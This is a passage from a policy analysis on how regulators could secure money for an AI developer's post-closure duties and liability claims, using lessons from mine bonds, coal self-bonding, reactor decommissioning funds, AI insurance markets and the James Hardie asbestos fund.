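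The study selected mines whose bonds had failed, so it shows little about how often bonds fail. GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2005) covered a broader set of 48 operations on federal land whose operators had stopped work without restoring the site. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages the land, had restoration cost estimates for 43 of them, totalling $136 million. Financial assurance had paid or guaranteed $69 million, about half, and government agencies and others had added $10.6 million. That left $56.4 million with no source of funding. Assurance was inadequate at 25 of the 48 operations because some operators had provided none, others had provided less than the latest estimate, and some guarantors had gone bankrupt.

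Adding up totals across companies can hide a shortfall. In 2008 GAO reported that the bureau had estimated a $28 million shortfall at 52 operations, when the actual figure was about $61 million. According to GAO, the bureau had compared total assurance with total costs, so extra money at some mines appeared to cover gaps at others, even though a regulator can't spend one company's surplus on another company's site.

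Regulators can close much of the gap between the financial assurance they hold and the estimated costs. In 2018, British Columbia held C$1.6 billion against estimated mine cleanup costs of C$2.8 billion, according to The Narwhal's *B.C. taxpayers on the hook for $1.2 billion in mine cleanup costs*. The Office of the Auditor General of British Columbia (2022) put the shortfall at about C$1.14 billion in March 2021. By March 2024, the province held C$4.13 billion against C$4.46 billion, or 93% (Weber, Otruba and colleagues, 2026, *Next Steps for Responsible Mining*). But the estimate had grown by 59% since 2018, so bonds that fully covered the 2018 estimate would have covered only 63% of the 2024 one.

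Even the 93% figure may be too high. An outside analysis for the campaign group Wildsight put the cost of treating polluted water from the Elk Valley coal mines at C$6.4 billion over 60 years, more than the province's estimate for all its mines. Wildsight says the bonds for the Elk Valley mines total C$3.7 billion, while Weber and colleagues cite an earlier figure of about C$1.9 billion. The comparison also depends on discounting. If the C$6.4 billion is an undiscounted total spread evenly over the 60 years, its present value at a 2% discount rate is about C$3.7 billion, the same as Wildsight's figure for the bonds, but that doesn't include the cost of restoring the land.

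### Why estimates run low

The company usually writes the estimate, and it knows more about the site than the regulator does. The Minnesota study found that some mining companies knew about pollution problems and hid them. In British Columbia, officials and the company settle the amount confidentially, so outsiders can't check the assumptions. Nevada publishes its cost estimates and reviews them at least every three years. An AI regulator could publish most of a developer's estimate. It could withhold details that would help someone steal the model weights, and pay an independent engineer to check those.

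Estimates also tend to assume an orderly closure. The Zortman and Landusky mines closed while mining was under way, so the state had to discard the clean-up plans in the permit because they no longer matched the site. Equipment that could have helped with the clean-up went to another mine. The closure also raised the price of electricity, because the mines had been the local power company's largest commercial customer and the remaining customers had to cover the fixed costs. An AI developer that fails suddenly might similarly lose its bulk discount on computing, along with the engineers who know where every copy of the weights is.

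A regulator then pays more for the same work. At Gilt Edge, the South Dakota mine behind the 25% recommendation, the EPA took over and hired the Army Corps of Engineers, which managed a contractor under the state's oversight. Each layer added overhead. Public agencies also have to follow procurement rules and answer lawsuits over their choices, both of which a private owner can often avoid.

These problems are at least partly fixable. The Minnesota study found that estimates for reshaping and replanting land were reasonably accurate, and that most of the large overruns came from water pollution that nobody had properly investigated. It found no company that had abandoned a mine permitted and bonded since the early 2000s, when standards became stricter. However, many of those mines were still young in 2016, so their bonds had not yet been fully tested.

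### Funding the expected cost or a bad case

A fund can fall short even if the estimate behind it is right on average. Suppose the example developer's $100 million a year in claims is the average of a 90% chance of $60 million a year and a 10% chance of $460 million a year. A claims account of $1.28 billion would have about $510 million left over in the lower-cost case. In the higher-cost case, the claims would require $5.9 billion, and the account could pay only 22% of them.

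In *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990), the economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed that a company whose activity has uncertain effects post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the largest harm it could cause. The company earns interest on the bond and gets the money back as it shows that the harm will be smaller. This puts the burden of proof on the company, so it has a reason to research its own risks instead of avoiding bad news.

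The main objection to funding the bad case is the cost, because it would tie up another $4.6 billion. If the developer could earn a real return of 10% by investing that money in its business, while the fund earns 2%, it would lose $370 million a year, several times the expected claims. Such a rule could stop useful work or leave the field to the richest companies. Shavell's finding that the best minimum asset requirement is below the full possible loss supports this objection. No company could post a bond covering the full possible loss from catastrophic AI harm.

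Whether a cheaper arrangement exists depends on how closely developers' losses are linked. An insurer that covers many companies whose losses are unrelated can plan for the average loss, because it can use premiums from companies with few claims to pay the claims of others. But a single court ruling on training data could affect every developer at once, which is one reason insurers find AI risk hard to price. A sensible compromise is to fund the duties account at a cautious level, since a bad case there costs relatively little more, and to fund expected claims in cash, with a guarantee or insurance to cover claims above that amount.

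### Estimating without a claims history

A regulator can estimate the cost of an AI developer's duties by asking data centres and security firms for quotes, and could have a contractor take over a retired model for a month to see what the work involves. Estimating the cost of claims requires records of past cases. Actuaries who value asbestos claims have decades of records showing how many people sue, when they sue and how much they receive. For frontier AI, there are a few settlements, many undecided cases and no experience of how claims develop after a large developer closes. This limited record may also be a poor guide to future claims, because new models can cause new kinds of harm and the EU's liability rules for AI are only just taking effect.

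Staged estimates are a way to start without that history. The regulator could first set a rough minimum using things it can count, such as revenue, users and the number of sites that hold the weights. As claims arrive, it could give the company's own record more influence. Actuaries do this with a credibility weight, *Z*, between 0 and 1:

new estimate = *Z* × (company's own average) + (1 − *Z*) × (previous estimate).

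Suppose the example developer's claims average $40 million a year over three years, and the regulator gives this short record a weight of 0.3. The estimate falls from $100 million a year to $82 million, and the target for the claims account falls from $1.28 billion to $1.05 billion.

Several years with few claims can be misleading because people may sue long after a model's release. The regulator should track claims by the year of the model's release and compare each model only with others of the same age. It should also be slower to release money than to ask for more. Colorado's return of $2.5 million to Summitville's owner shows the risk of releasing money too early.

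Raising the target works only while the company can still pay. By the time regulators understood that rock at the Gilt Edge mine would produce acid, the owner no longer had enough cash flow to get a guarantee from a third party. The state accepted the company's own promise to pay $6 million, and the company later went bankrupt. Reactor owners report on their funds at least every two years, and every year once closure is within five years or a merger is under way. An AI developer may not know five years in advance that it will close, so its regulator would need an annual estimate, plus a new one whenever the company substantially updates a model, faces a major lawsuit, loses a large share of its revenue or agrees to a sale.

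## Choosing between cash, guarantees, insurance and a company's own promise

The example developer needs to secure about $2.2 billion, made up of $0.90 billion for its duties and $1.28 billion for claims. It could put cash in a trust fund, or in escrow, where a third party holds the money and releases it when stated conditions are met. It could pay a bank or insurer to promise payment through a letter of credit, a surety bond or liability insurance. It could also offer a guarantee from its parent company or its own promise to pay. The cheapest of these instruments are also the most likely to fail along with the company. The table gives typical terms, which vary with the law and the contract.

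| Instrument | Who holds the money | What triggers payment | Cost to the company | Who can cancel | If the holder or guarantor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid trust fund | An independent trustee | Approved work, or the regulator's written order | The full amount upfront, plus fees | Nobody, without the regulator's consent | The assets stay separate and a new trustee takes over |
| Escrow | An escrow agent | The conditions in the contract | The full amount, plus a fee | The parties, if they all agree | The money is safe only if the agent kept it separate |
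| Surety bond | The surety, until it pays | The company's failure to do the work | A yearly premium, often with collateral | In coal mining, nobody during the bond's term | The regulator must claim against the failed surety |
| Letter of credit | The bank, until it pays | The regulator's signed demand | A yearly fee and less room to borrow | The bank, by giving notice that it won't renew | The regulator needs a replacement quickly |
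| Liability insurance | The insurer, until it pays | A claim that the policy covers | A premium, plus losses below the deductible | The insurer, usually at renewal | Victims may recover little |
| Parent guarantee | The parent, among its own assets | The subsidiary's failure to do the work | Almost nothing | The parent, after notice | The regulator joins the parent's other creditors |
| Self-guarantee | The company | The regulator's demand | Almost nothing | The regulator, if the company fails a financial test | Nobody else has promised to pay |

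### Cash that has left the company

A trust fund is the most dependable instrument because the company has already handed over the money. Its terms still matter, including in bankruptcy, which a later section covers. The NRC's *Consolidated NMSS Decommissioning Guidance* contains a model trust agreement for businesses that handle radioactive material. The trustee pays the company only for work under an approved plan, and only after the NRC has had 30 days' notice. No withdrawal can exceed 10% of the remaining money without the NRC's written approval. The trustee also can't invest in the company's shares or debt. An AI regulator should probably extend that ban to chipmakers and rival developers, whose shares could fall at the same time as the company's.

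The drawback is the cost. If the example developer could earn 10% in its business and the fund earns 2%, as assumed earlier, a full $2.18 billion fund would cost it about $174 million a year in lost returns. The developer could pay in gradually instead, but Malone and Winslow point out in *Financial Assurance* that if it stops paying, the regulator has only the money already in the trust and its earnings.

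Escrow works best for a known sum over a short period. It would suit the last $450 million instalment of the Bartz settlement, because the amount and the recipients are already fixed. It suits future lawsuits less well, because someone would have to specify in advance the exact conditions for releasing the money.

### Promises from sureties and banks

With a surety bond, an insurer or bank promises to pay the regulator if the company doesn't meet its obligation, and can then try to recover the money from the company. American coal mines rely mainly on these bonds, which made up 76% of the $10.2 billion of financial assurance for restoring mined land in 2017, according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018).

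Surety bonds appeal to companies because they tie up less cash. *Peabody's Strategies for Survival Ignore Market Realities and Risk Backfiring* (2016), an analysis by the energy research group IEEFA, estimated that the coal company Peabody saved tens of millions of dollars a year in premiums by not buying bonds for about $1.3 billion of clean-up. If the saving was $20 million a year, the annual premium would have been about 1.5% of the bonds' value. Sureties may also demand collateral, which they can keep if they have to pay. *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding* (Cohn, 2018), a report for a campaign group in the western states, found coal companies that had posted collateral worth 5.5% to 45% of the value of their bonds.

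On those terms, the example developer would pay about $33 million a year in premiums and tie up between $120 million and $980 million as collateral. Including lost returns on the collateral, the bonds would cost $42 million to $111 million a year, compared with $174 million for the trust fund. Sureties know coal mines much better than they know AI companies, so a developer might well pay more.

A surety may do little to make a developer more careful. According to Malone and Winslow, a surety for a coal mine looks at the company's credit and finances, and the premium is not directly related to the risk of damage from the mine. A rich but careless company can therefore get a low premium, which weakens the case for using a guarantor.

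Sureties also prefer obligations with a clear end. State mining regulators told GAO that surety bonds suit short, well-defined work, and some programmes let mines use trust funds instead for long-term water treatment. An obligation to guard model weights for 30 years would be hard to bond for the same reason.

A surety can fail too. Alabama held $760,000 in bonds from a surety that became insolvent, and by May 2017 it had collected only $127,000. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond. These sums are small, but a few firms carry most of the risk. *Who will pay to clean up coal strip mines?*, from WORC, which also published Cohn's report, found that six sureties had written 79% of the surety bonds on western coal mines by July 2019.

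A letter of credit gives the regulator quicker access to money. Under the NRC's model letter, the regulator sends the bank a demand and a signed statement that the money is due. The bank then has 30 days to pay it into a trust that the company set up in advance. The bank does not decide who is right in any dispute between the regulator and the company. The company must repay the bank, so the bank will usually treat the letter much like a loan.

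The model letter of credit lasts at least a year and renews automatically unless the bank gives at least 90 days' notice. If the company can't find a replacement within 30 days, the NRC may draw the full amount before the letter expires. An AI scheme that accepts any cancellable promise should copy this clause, because a bank is most likely to withdraw when the company is getting weaker. The clause works only if someone at the regulator reads the notice and acts on it within about two months.

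### The ratios behind a self-guarantee

A parent guarantee or self-guarantee costs almost nothing because no outsider takes on the risk. Regulators accept one if the guarantor passes a test of financial strength. Under the federal coal rules that Malone and Winslow describe, a company must have operated continuously for at least five years and meet one of these conditions:

- a credit rating of A or higher on its most recent bonds;
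- a net worth of at least $10 million, total liabilities of no more than 2.5 times net worth, and current assets of at least 1.2 times current liabilities;
- fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million, with the same two ratios.

Net worth is what a company owns minus what it owes. Current assets are cash and anything the company expects to turn into cash within a year, and current liabilities are the bills due in that year. A company's self-guarantees also can't total more than 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States. Tangible net worth excludes assets such as patents and goodwill. A company that stops qualifying has 90 days to find another form of financial assurance, or it must stop mining and start restoring the land.

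Some states set different tests, which the Idaho Department of Lands' *Corporate Guarantees and Self-Insurance as Financial Assurance* (2020) compares. One of Arizona's tests accepts a lower credit rating, BBB, but requires tangible net worth of at least six times the clean-up cost. A parent company cancelling its guarantee there must give 120 days' notice and provide a replacement if its subsidiary doesn't. Nevada lets a corporate guarantee cover up to 75% of the required amount. Pennsylvania refuses self-guarantees for long-term obligations of uncertain length, such as treating polluted mine water.

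Suppose the example developer has $30 billion in tangible assets, all in the United States, including $18 billion of chips and data centres, and owes $15 billion. Its net worth is then $15 billion, and its ratio of liabilities to net worth is 1, well below the limit of 2.5. If it has enough current assets, the federal coal test would let it guarantee up to $3.75 billion itself, so it would not have to set aside anything for its $2.18 billion target.

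Now suppose demand for AI falls and the equipment loses half its value. Net worth drops to $6 billion. Liabilities are exactly 2.5 times net worth, so the company still passes that test, but it can guarantee only $1.5 billion. It has 90 days to find another $0.68 billion. Its rivals own similar equipment and may be asking the same banks for help.

The test measures whether a company could pay today, but the regulator needs to know whether it could pay after its business has declined. One company's bad year is not much of a problem if the others are healthy, but many self-guarantees can fail at once if the whole industry declines.

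### Coal's self-guarantees in 2015 and 2016

Coal regulators call self-guarantees self-bonds. Between August 2015 and April 2016, the three largest US coal companies filed for bankruptcy. According to Cohn, Alpha Natural Resources had more than $655 million in self-bonds, Arch Coal had $486 million and Peabody had $1.2 billion. In June 2016, bankrupt companies had $2.2 billion of the $3.9 billion in self-bonds nationwide, according to federal figures that Fortune (2016) reported.

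The tests missed the danger partly because they relied on out-of-date values. When Peabody left bankruptcy, it cut the value of its land and coal by 63%, from $10.3 billion to $3.8 billion. Its applications to self-bond had used figures from before the cut. Mines are rarely sold, so nobody had a market price to check those figures against. AI developers' chips are easier to price, but a test based on last year's accounts could still miss a sudden fall in their value.

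Companies could also choose which part of the group took the test. Arch qualified through a subsidiary, Arch Western Resources, that had much less debt than its parent. But Arch had pledged the subsidiary as collateral for its own debts, and the two went bankrupt together. A regulator should therefore test the whole group and count every guarantee the subsidiary has given to lenders.

Once the companies were in trouble, the states had few good options. Demanding real security would use up cash the companies needed to survive, and if the mines closed, the states would be left with the clean-up. Alpha cited such demands from Wyoming and West Virginia when it filed for bankruptcy. Peabody told the court that it could not keep its mines running if it had to secure the full amount (Barba, 2016, *Peabody Reaches Deal With Regulators On Outstanding Reclamation Obligations*).

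The states settled for priority claims on a fraction of the self-bonded amounts. Wyoming got priority for about 15% of the $897 million that Alpha and Arch had self-bonded there, the Associated Press (2016) reported. World Coal's *Peabody reaches agreements on financial assurances for mine restorations* described a similar deal that gave several states a shared first claim on up to $200 million, about a sixth of Peabody's self-bonds.

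Still, all three companies reorganised, kept mining and largely replaced their self-bonds in the process, so the public was not left with a $2.3 billion bill. Peabody arranged $1.26 billion in surety bonds, according to World Coal's *Peabody Energy announces plans for US reclamation assurances*. Cohn found that self-bonds in four western states fell from about $2.6 billion in 2015 to $577 million in 2018. The states were fortunate that the mines were worth keeping open. A developer whose models nobody wants would have less reason to reorganise, and its regulator would have less to bargain with.

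Things ended much worse where coal companies had insured themselves for the benefits they owed to miners with black lung disease. Alpha and two other companies that filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2016 had posted $27.4 million in collateral. GAO reported that responsibility for an estimated $865 million in benefits then passed to a federal fund. Alpha alone had posted $12 million against $494 million of that liability. A reorganised company needs bonds to keep mining, but it can do business without paying its former workers. The black lung claims came from people the industry had already harmed, so they are a closer match for injury claims against an AI developer.

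Self-guarantees save sound companies from paying for protection they don't need, which is the strongest argument for them. But a company sound enough to pass a good test can usually buy another instrument at a reasonable price, as the Bureau of Land Management pointed out when it ended self-guarantees for hardrock mines in 2001. In 2018, GAO asked Congress to consider ending them for coal mines too.

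### Missing and deficient paperwork

Regulators also have to check that the assurance exists. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1986) found that only 46% of operators in the states it reviewed had filed their financial assurance documents, and that 34% of the documents filed were deficient. If each operator filed one set, about 30% of operators had filed adequate documents. The rules were fairly new, but GAO also found that the EPA often failed to act against violators.

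There are far fewer frontier AI developers than waste sites, so a regulator could check every document. It could ask the bank or surety directly to confirm each promise, and bar the developer from releasing a new model until the regulator has a reply.

A valid financial assurance may still not provide enough money. From July 2007 to June 2016, coal operators forfeited more than 450 financial assurances, which regulators collected because the operators had not restored the land. GAO reported in 2018 that, excluding shared bond pools, the money covered the required work in about 52% of cases and fell short in 22%. In the rest, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough.

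### What insurers sell AI developers

Insurance could pay claims above the expected amount, but insurers currently sell AI developers very little. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, puts the limits of specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per customer. The upper limit equals the amount the example developer expects to pay in claims every six months.

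The largest developers can get somewhat more cover. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) said the figure was disputed. In the previous section's bad case, claims exceeded the example developer's fund by $4.6 billion. A $300 million policy would pay less than 7% of that shortfall.

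The Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times described this gap in October 2026. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers want billions of dollars of cover and can afford it, but that nobody sells it. Nick Studer, who heads insurance broking at Marsh, agreed that there was too little cover but said this was changing.

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, the company that writes much of the industry's standard wording introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had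 filed across 49 states by mid-2026.

An insurer that files an AI exclusion can choose whether to use it. AIG, for instance, said it had no plans to do so, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Marsh has said it will advise clients to leave insurers that impose AI exclusions. But a developer that relies on an ordinary policy could still lose its AI cover at the next renewal.

Specialist policies can also have gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer can't explain. Read strictly, the black-box exclusion could apply to every frontier model. A regulator would need to read the policy itself, because a certificate showing a $50 million limit would not show these conditions.

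Insurers have reasons to be cautious. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but would struggle if a fault in one widely used model caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers also can't easily check how customers use AI, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones.

Anthropic similarly warns investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, that the whole industry might lack capacity for a catastrophe and that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. The National Law Review quotes its conclusion that this could leave "potentially significant uninsured losses". Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the prospectus also shows insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5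 billion Bartz settlement. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

### Developers that insure themselves

With so little cover for sale, developers have looked at insuring themselves. Reuters (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed forming a captive, an insurer that a business owns to cover its own risks. Anthropic was reportedly using some of its own funds for potential settlements. Reuters could not verify the report. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* put the investor funds available to OpenAI at roughly $60 billion, but these funds are not financial assurance because OpenAI can also spend them on chips.

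A captive separates the money somewhat better, because it is a separate company supervised by an insurance regulator. But no outsider takes on the risk unless the captive buys cover from other insurers. CSIS calls this arrangement a "balance sheet partition". Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that captives lack the independence to act as a real check on their owners. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative, but the argument is sound. A parent that controls its captive may be able to take money back through dividends or loans. An AI regulator could accept a captive if such payments required the AI regulator's approval, but the captive would then work much like a more complicated trust fund.

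### Yearly policies and late claims

Even a large policy would be poorly suited to long-term liabilities. Many policies for professional and technology risks are claims-made, which means they cover claims made while the policy is in force, usually for one year. When a developer closes and stops paying premiums, the cover ends, even for harm that happened earlier. For example, a policy that ended when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o would not have covered the Wan family's suit eight months later unless OpenAI had already told the insurer about the case.

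A company can buy an extension, called tail cover, for claims that arrive after the policy ends. Insurers typically sell it for a few years, but the developer in the earlier EU example would need about seven years of cover after closure for ordinary injuries and 22 for latent ones. It would also have to pay for the extension when it was running out of money, so a scheme that relies on tail cover should make the company buy it in advance or put the money for it in trust.

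Occurrence policies cover harm that happens during the policy year, no matter when the claim is made, so they suit slow injuries much better than claims-made policies do. General liability policies often work this way, but insurers are adding AI exclusions to them. Occurrence policies also would not cover an injury that first happens after the company closes, for example if a customer is still running its own copy of the model.

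Liability insurance also doesn't cover continuing duties such as guarding a model's weights, because it pays only when someone makes a claim against the company. Guarding the weights is an ordinary expense that somebody must pay every month.

### Escrow that protects customers

Some AI businesses may already use escrow, but for other purposes. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for paying AI agents. If an agent is preparing a report, an escrow account holds the customer's fee until someone has checked the work. If the agent needs the customer's money up front, for example to trade currency, an underwriter can promise to repay specified losses and can require the agent's provider to post collateral.

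Escrow could work well for a job with a clear price and a result that someone can check. It protects only the parties to that job, and the money leaves escrow once the job is settled. A stranger whom the agent defames or a business whose servers it damages would have no claim on the money, even if the accounts held billions of dollars when the developer failed.

A customer that depends on a model might also ask the developer to place the model's weights in escrow. Software buyers have long used similar arrangements, in which a third party keeps a copy of the program and gives it to the buyer if the supplier goes out of business. Escrow keeps the customer's service running, but it provides no money for victims and makes the duty to guard the weights harder to end. If the developer failed, customers would receive new copies just as a trustee was trying to account for the old ones. A regulator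 should require the developer to list these agreements in its closure plan, and should have the power to block a release to a customer that can't keep the weights secure.

### Matching the instruments to AI liabilities

Cash in a trust fund should pay for guarding weights and keeping records, because the work needs steady payments for years and a large developer can afford the $0.90 billion. Until the fund is full, a letter of credit can cover the rest, with the clause that lets the regulator draw the money if the bank withdraws. A small trust account would also suit warnings and incident response for openly released weights. Money for settlements that the company pays in instalments should be held in escrow.

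For expected claims, a letter of credit is a reasonable choice while the developer is financially healthy. It ties up less money than cash, and the regulator can increase or reduce it as the claims record grows. If the letter cost 1.5% a year and the bank required 15% collateral, using it to secure the $1.28 billion and cash to secure the duties would cost the example developer about $107 million a year, compared with $174 million for an all-cash fund.

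Claims above the expected amount are the hardest to secure. Liability insurance should count only up to its limit, and only for the claims and years it covers. A parent guarantee could add much more if the parent must replace it before leaving and earns most of its money outside AI. A self-guarantee adds nothing to what victims could already claim from the company, so a regulator should not count it toward either account. None of these instruments can cover a catastrophe, which would need an industry pool, catastrophe bonds or government money.

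The developer has to replace the letter of credit for claims with cash before it closes, because a closed company can't pay the bank's yearly fee. If it delays, it may have to find $1.28 billion while it is losing customers and revenue.

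## Timing payments so the fund is full before revenue falls

The example developer has to put about $2.2 billion into its fund before it closes. The due dates largely determine how much of that it pays, because a company in trouble has many other uses for its money. Suppose the developer fails after six years in which its revenue is $10 billion, $14 billion, $16 billion, $12 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion. For simplicity, the fund earns no interest.

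### How a run-down leaves the fund short

A levy of 3% of revenue can leave the fund short because it shrinks when revenue falls. By the end of year 3, the levy has raised $1.2 billion, and if revenue stayed at $16 billion, it would fill the fund early in year 6. Instead, revenue falls, and the levy drops from $480 million in year 3 to $60 million in year 6. When the developer fails, the fund holds $1.8 billion, which is $400 million less than it needs.

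A developer's liabilities don't fall with its revenue. Guarding a model's weights costs about the same whether the model has a hundred million users or none, and people can still sue over models the developer released at its peak. In year 6, a 3% rise in the target would add $66 million, more than the levy raises that year, so the gap would grow even while the company was still paying.

The developer also becomes less able to close the gap. At the end of year 4, the fund is $640 million short, about 5% of that year's revenue. At the end of year 6, it is $400 million short, but that is 20% of that year's revenue, and the developer's computing suppliers want the same cash.

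A regulator could demand the missing money earlier, but the demand might ruin the company. At the end of year 5, the fund is $460 million short. If there is a 60% chance that a demand for the full amount would ruin the developer before it paid anything, the regulator can expect to collect $184 million. If the regulator thinks the developer has a 50% chance of recovering and paying in full later, it can expect $230 million by waiting. So it waits, and a year later it faces the same choice with a weaker company. The forecast of a recovery probably comes from the company, which has an incentive to be optimistic. But the bankruptcy of the coal company Alpha suggests that demanding the money is also risky.

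### Cost risk, revenue risk and investment risk

A fund can run short even if its owner never misses a payment. Burns, Henderson and colleagues (1982), in *Funding Nuclear Power Plant Decommissioning*, separated three risks that earlier studies of reactor funds had mixed together:

- Cost risk is the chance that the work will cost more than expected, because engineers misjudged it or the regulator changed the standard.
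- Revenue risk is the chance that the company will earn too little to make its payments.
- Investment risk is the chance that money already in the fund will earn less than planned.

A remedy for one of these risks may do nothing about the others. Putting the whole fund in government bonds won't cover the shortfall if the cost estimate was a fifth of the true figure, and even a perfect estimate won't fill the fund if the company stops paying into it.

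A fund can look cheaper than it is if the discount rate reflects the wrong risk. Many studies discounted the future cost of retiring a reactor at the utility's cost of capital, the return its investors demand. That return is high because the utility's revenue is uncertain, but this uncertainty doesn't make the clean-up any cheaper. Burns and colleagues give an example in which safe bonds pay 10% and a riskier portfolio pays 12% on average. After a year, $100 in the portfolio should be worth $112, but they would count only $110 of it towards a fixed bill, because the other $2 is a reward for taking risk. Without this correction, the riskiest fund would always seem the cheapest. An investment that paid 23 percentage points extra for risk would seem to cut customers' payments by about 99%.

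Utilities face less revenue risk than AI developers. If a reactor shuts early, state regulators can let its owner keep charging customers for the clean-up, and the owner can borrow against that income. Burns and colleagues therefore argued that after an early shutdown, this permission mattered more than advance payments into the fund. An AI developer's customers can leave, so early payment matters a great deal.

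An accident can also raise costs and cut revenue at the same time. Burns and colleagues estimated that a normal reactor retirement would cost about $50 million in 1981 dollars, but said that one following an accident could easily cost $1 billion. The owner would owe twenty times as much just as the reactor stopped earning money. A serious incident involving an AI model could similarly bring lawsuits and drive away customers in the same month.

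### James Hardie's A$293 million fund

James Hardie, an Australian building-products company, misjudged all three risks when it set up a fund for asbestos victims in 2001. Its subsidiaries had made asbestos products until 1987. Asbestos can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that can take 40 years or more after exposure to appear and then usually kills quickly. By the late 1990s the group's future lay in the United States, and it wanted to raise money and buy companies there without the asbestos liabilities putting investors off.

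On February 15, 2001, James Hardie gave a new body, the Medical Research and Compensation Foundation, control of the two subsidiaries that owed most of the compensation. The company announced that the foundation had enough money to pay every legitimate claim. The barrister D. F. Jackson, who led the New South Wales Government's *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Medical Research and Compensation Foundation* (2004), found this announcement seriously misleading.

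The subsidiaries had net assets of about A$214 million, and James Hardie's managers first proposed to give the foundation nothing more. The board wanted the total to exceed its actuaries' best estimate of the liabilities, A$286 million, so the company promised further payments that brought the total to A$293 million. Little of this was cash, and the rest was land the foundation let to James Hardie companies, loans it had made to them, and the right to the promised payments. The foundation therefore still relied on the group that had just separated from it.

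The estimate was far too low, partly because it left out the latest claims figures. In Jackson's report, the actuaries' estimates for mesothelioma, adjusted to a common date and discount rate, rose from A$204 million in October 1996 to A$333 million in February 2001, A$593 million six months later and A$970 million in September 2003. Jackson put the total liability for all asbestos diseases at A$1.5 billion or more, about five times what the foundation had started with.

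To show that the money would last, James Hardie assumed that the foundation's investments would earn 11.7% every year for 50 years. A dollar left invested for 50 years grows about 250-fold at that rate, compared with 29-fold at 7%, the discount rate in the actuaries' 1998 report. Jackson concluded that the company had picked the rate simply to make the model show a surplus.

When its money ran short, the foundation had no other source of funds, because James Hardie had no legal duty to add more. After the group moved its parent company to the Netherlands in October 2001, the former Australian parent could still call on the new one for up to A$1.9 billion if it needed the money to stay solvent. James Hardie offered the foundation A$18 million as part of a deal that would have ended this right. The foundation refused, and in March 2003 the two James Hardie companies cancelled the right anyway.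 By June 2004 the foundation's subsidiaries had A$179 million left, and Jackson expected the money to run out in the first half of 2007.

### Paying a share of free cash flow

In July 2004, during Jackson's inquiry, James Hardie accepted that it had given the foundation too little. The funding deed (*Exhibit 10.37*) records that James Hardie agreed to non-binding terms that December and signed the first full agreement with New South Wales a year later. A subsidiary pays into a new Asbestos Injuries Compensation Fund, and the parent company guarantees the payments.

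The agreement sets no limit on what James Hardie must pay in total, or on what any victim can receive. But in any one year the company never has to pay more than 35% of its free cash flow, broadly the cash its business generates, from the year before. In simplified form, the yearly payment is the smaller of

0.35*F* and *N* − *A*,

where *F* is the previous year's free cash flow, *N* is the expected cost of the next three years of claims and *A* is what the fund already holds.

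The limit became a problem within about two years of the first payment. In the year to March 2009, James Hardie made a net operating profit of US$96.9 million, but its operations used US$45 million more cash than they brought in. The company therefore owed nothing for the following year, as Insurance News' *Hardie avoids compensation fund contribution* reported, whereas a formula based on profit would have required a payment.

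In April 2009 the fund warned that it would probably be unable to cover its foreseeable liabilities within two years. That November, the state and federal governments announced a loan of up to A$320 million. In *Agreement in Principle*, a speech to the New South Wales parliament in December 2009, the finance minister Michael Daley explained that the 35% limit delays James Hardie's payments without reducing what it ultimately owes. The fund would repay the loan as the company's contributions recovered. As security, the state planned to take assets including the proceeds of old insurance policies, worth about A$320 million.

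Delays matter a great deal to people with mesothelioma. If the loan had fallen through, the fallback was to pay victims in instalments, and many of them would have died before the last one. Daley proposed changes to make the instalments fairer. One was to pay claims of A$25,000 or less in full, though very few victims had claims that small. Another was to let people choose between a larger first payment and a shorter schedule.

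The fund used the loan, and James Hardie's *Annual and transition report of foreign private issuers* shows US$30.9 million outstanding at one year-end. Exchange rates also put revenue at risk, because the company owed Australian dollars but earned mostly American ones. James Hardie (2013) calculated that a 10% move in the exchange rate could reduce its net income by US$94.6 million. An American developer with claims in Europe would have a similar problem.

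### What the uncapped duty achieved and the yearly limit cost

Donlevy and Ng (2026), in *Valuation of Asbestos-Related Disease Liabilities of former James Hardie entities*, put the present value of the remaining claims at A$1.35 billion in March 2026, down from A$1.47 billion a year earlier. Their low and high scenarios are A$1.09 billion and A$1.99 billion, and they warn that the true cost could fall outside that range. The fund received 298 mesothelioma claims that year, 21% fewer than they had expected. But if claims peaked two years later than they assume, the liability would be about 19% higher. The agreement calls only for the expected cost, so the estimate doesn't include the safety margin that Australian insurers must hold.

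The uncapped duty has worked much better than the original foundation. James Hardie had paid A$302 million by December 2009, and James Hardie's *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) shows another A$967.5 million in the five tax years to 2026. Together, these payments are more than four times the A$293 million of 2001, even without counting the years in between. When the estimates rose, the company owed more, so the risk of higher costs stayed with the business instead of passing to the victims. In the year to March 2026, the company contributed A$193.6 million, while the fund's net spending on claims was A$153 million.

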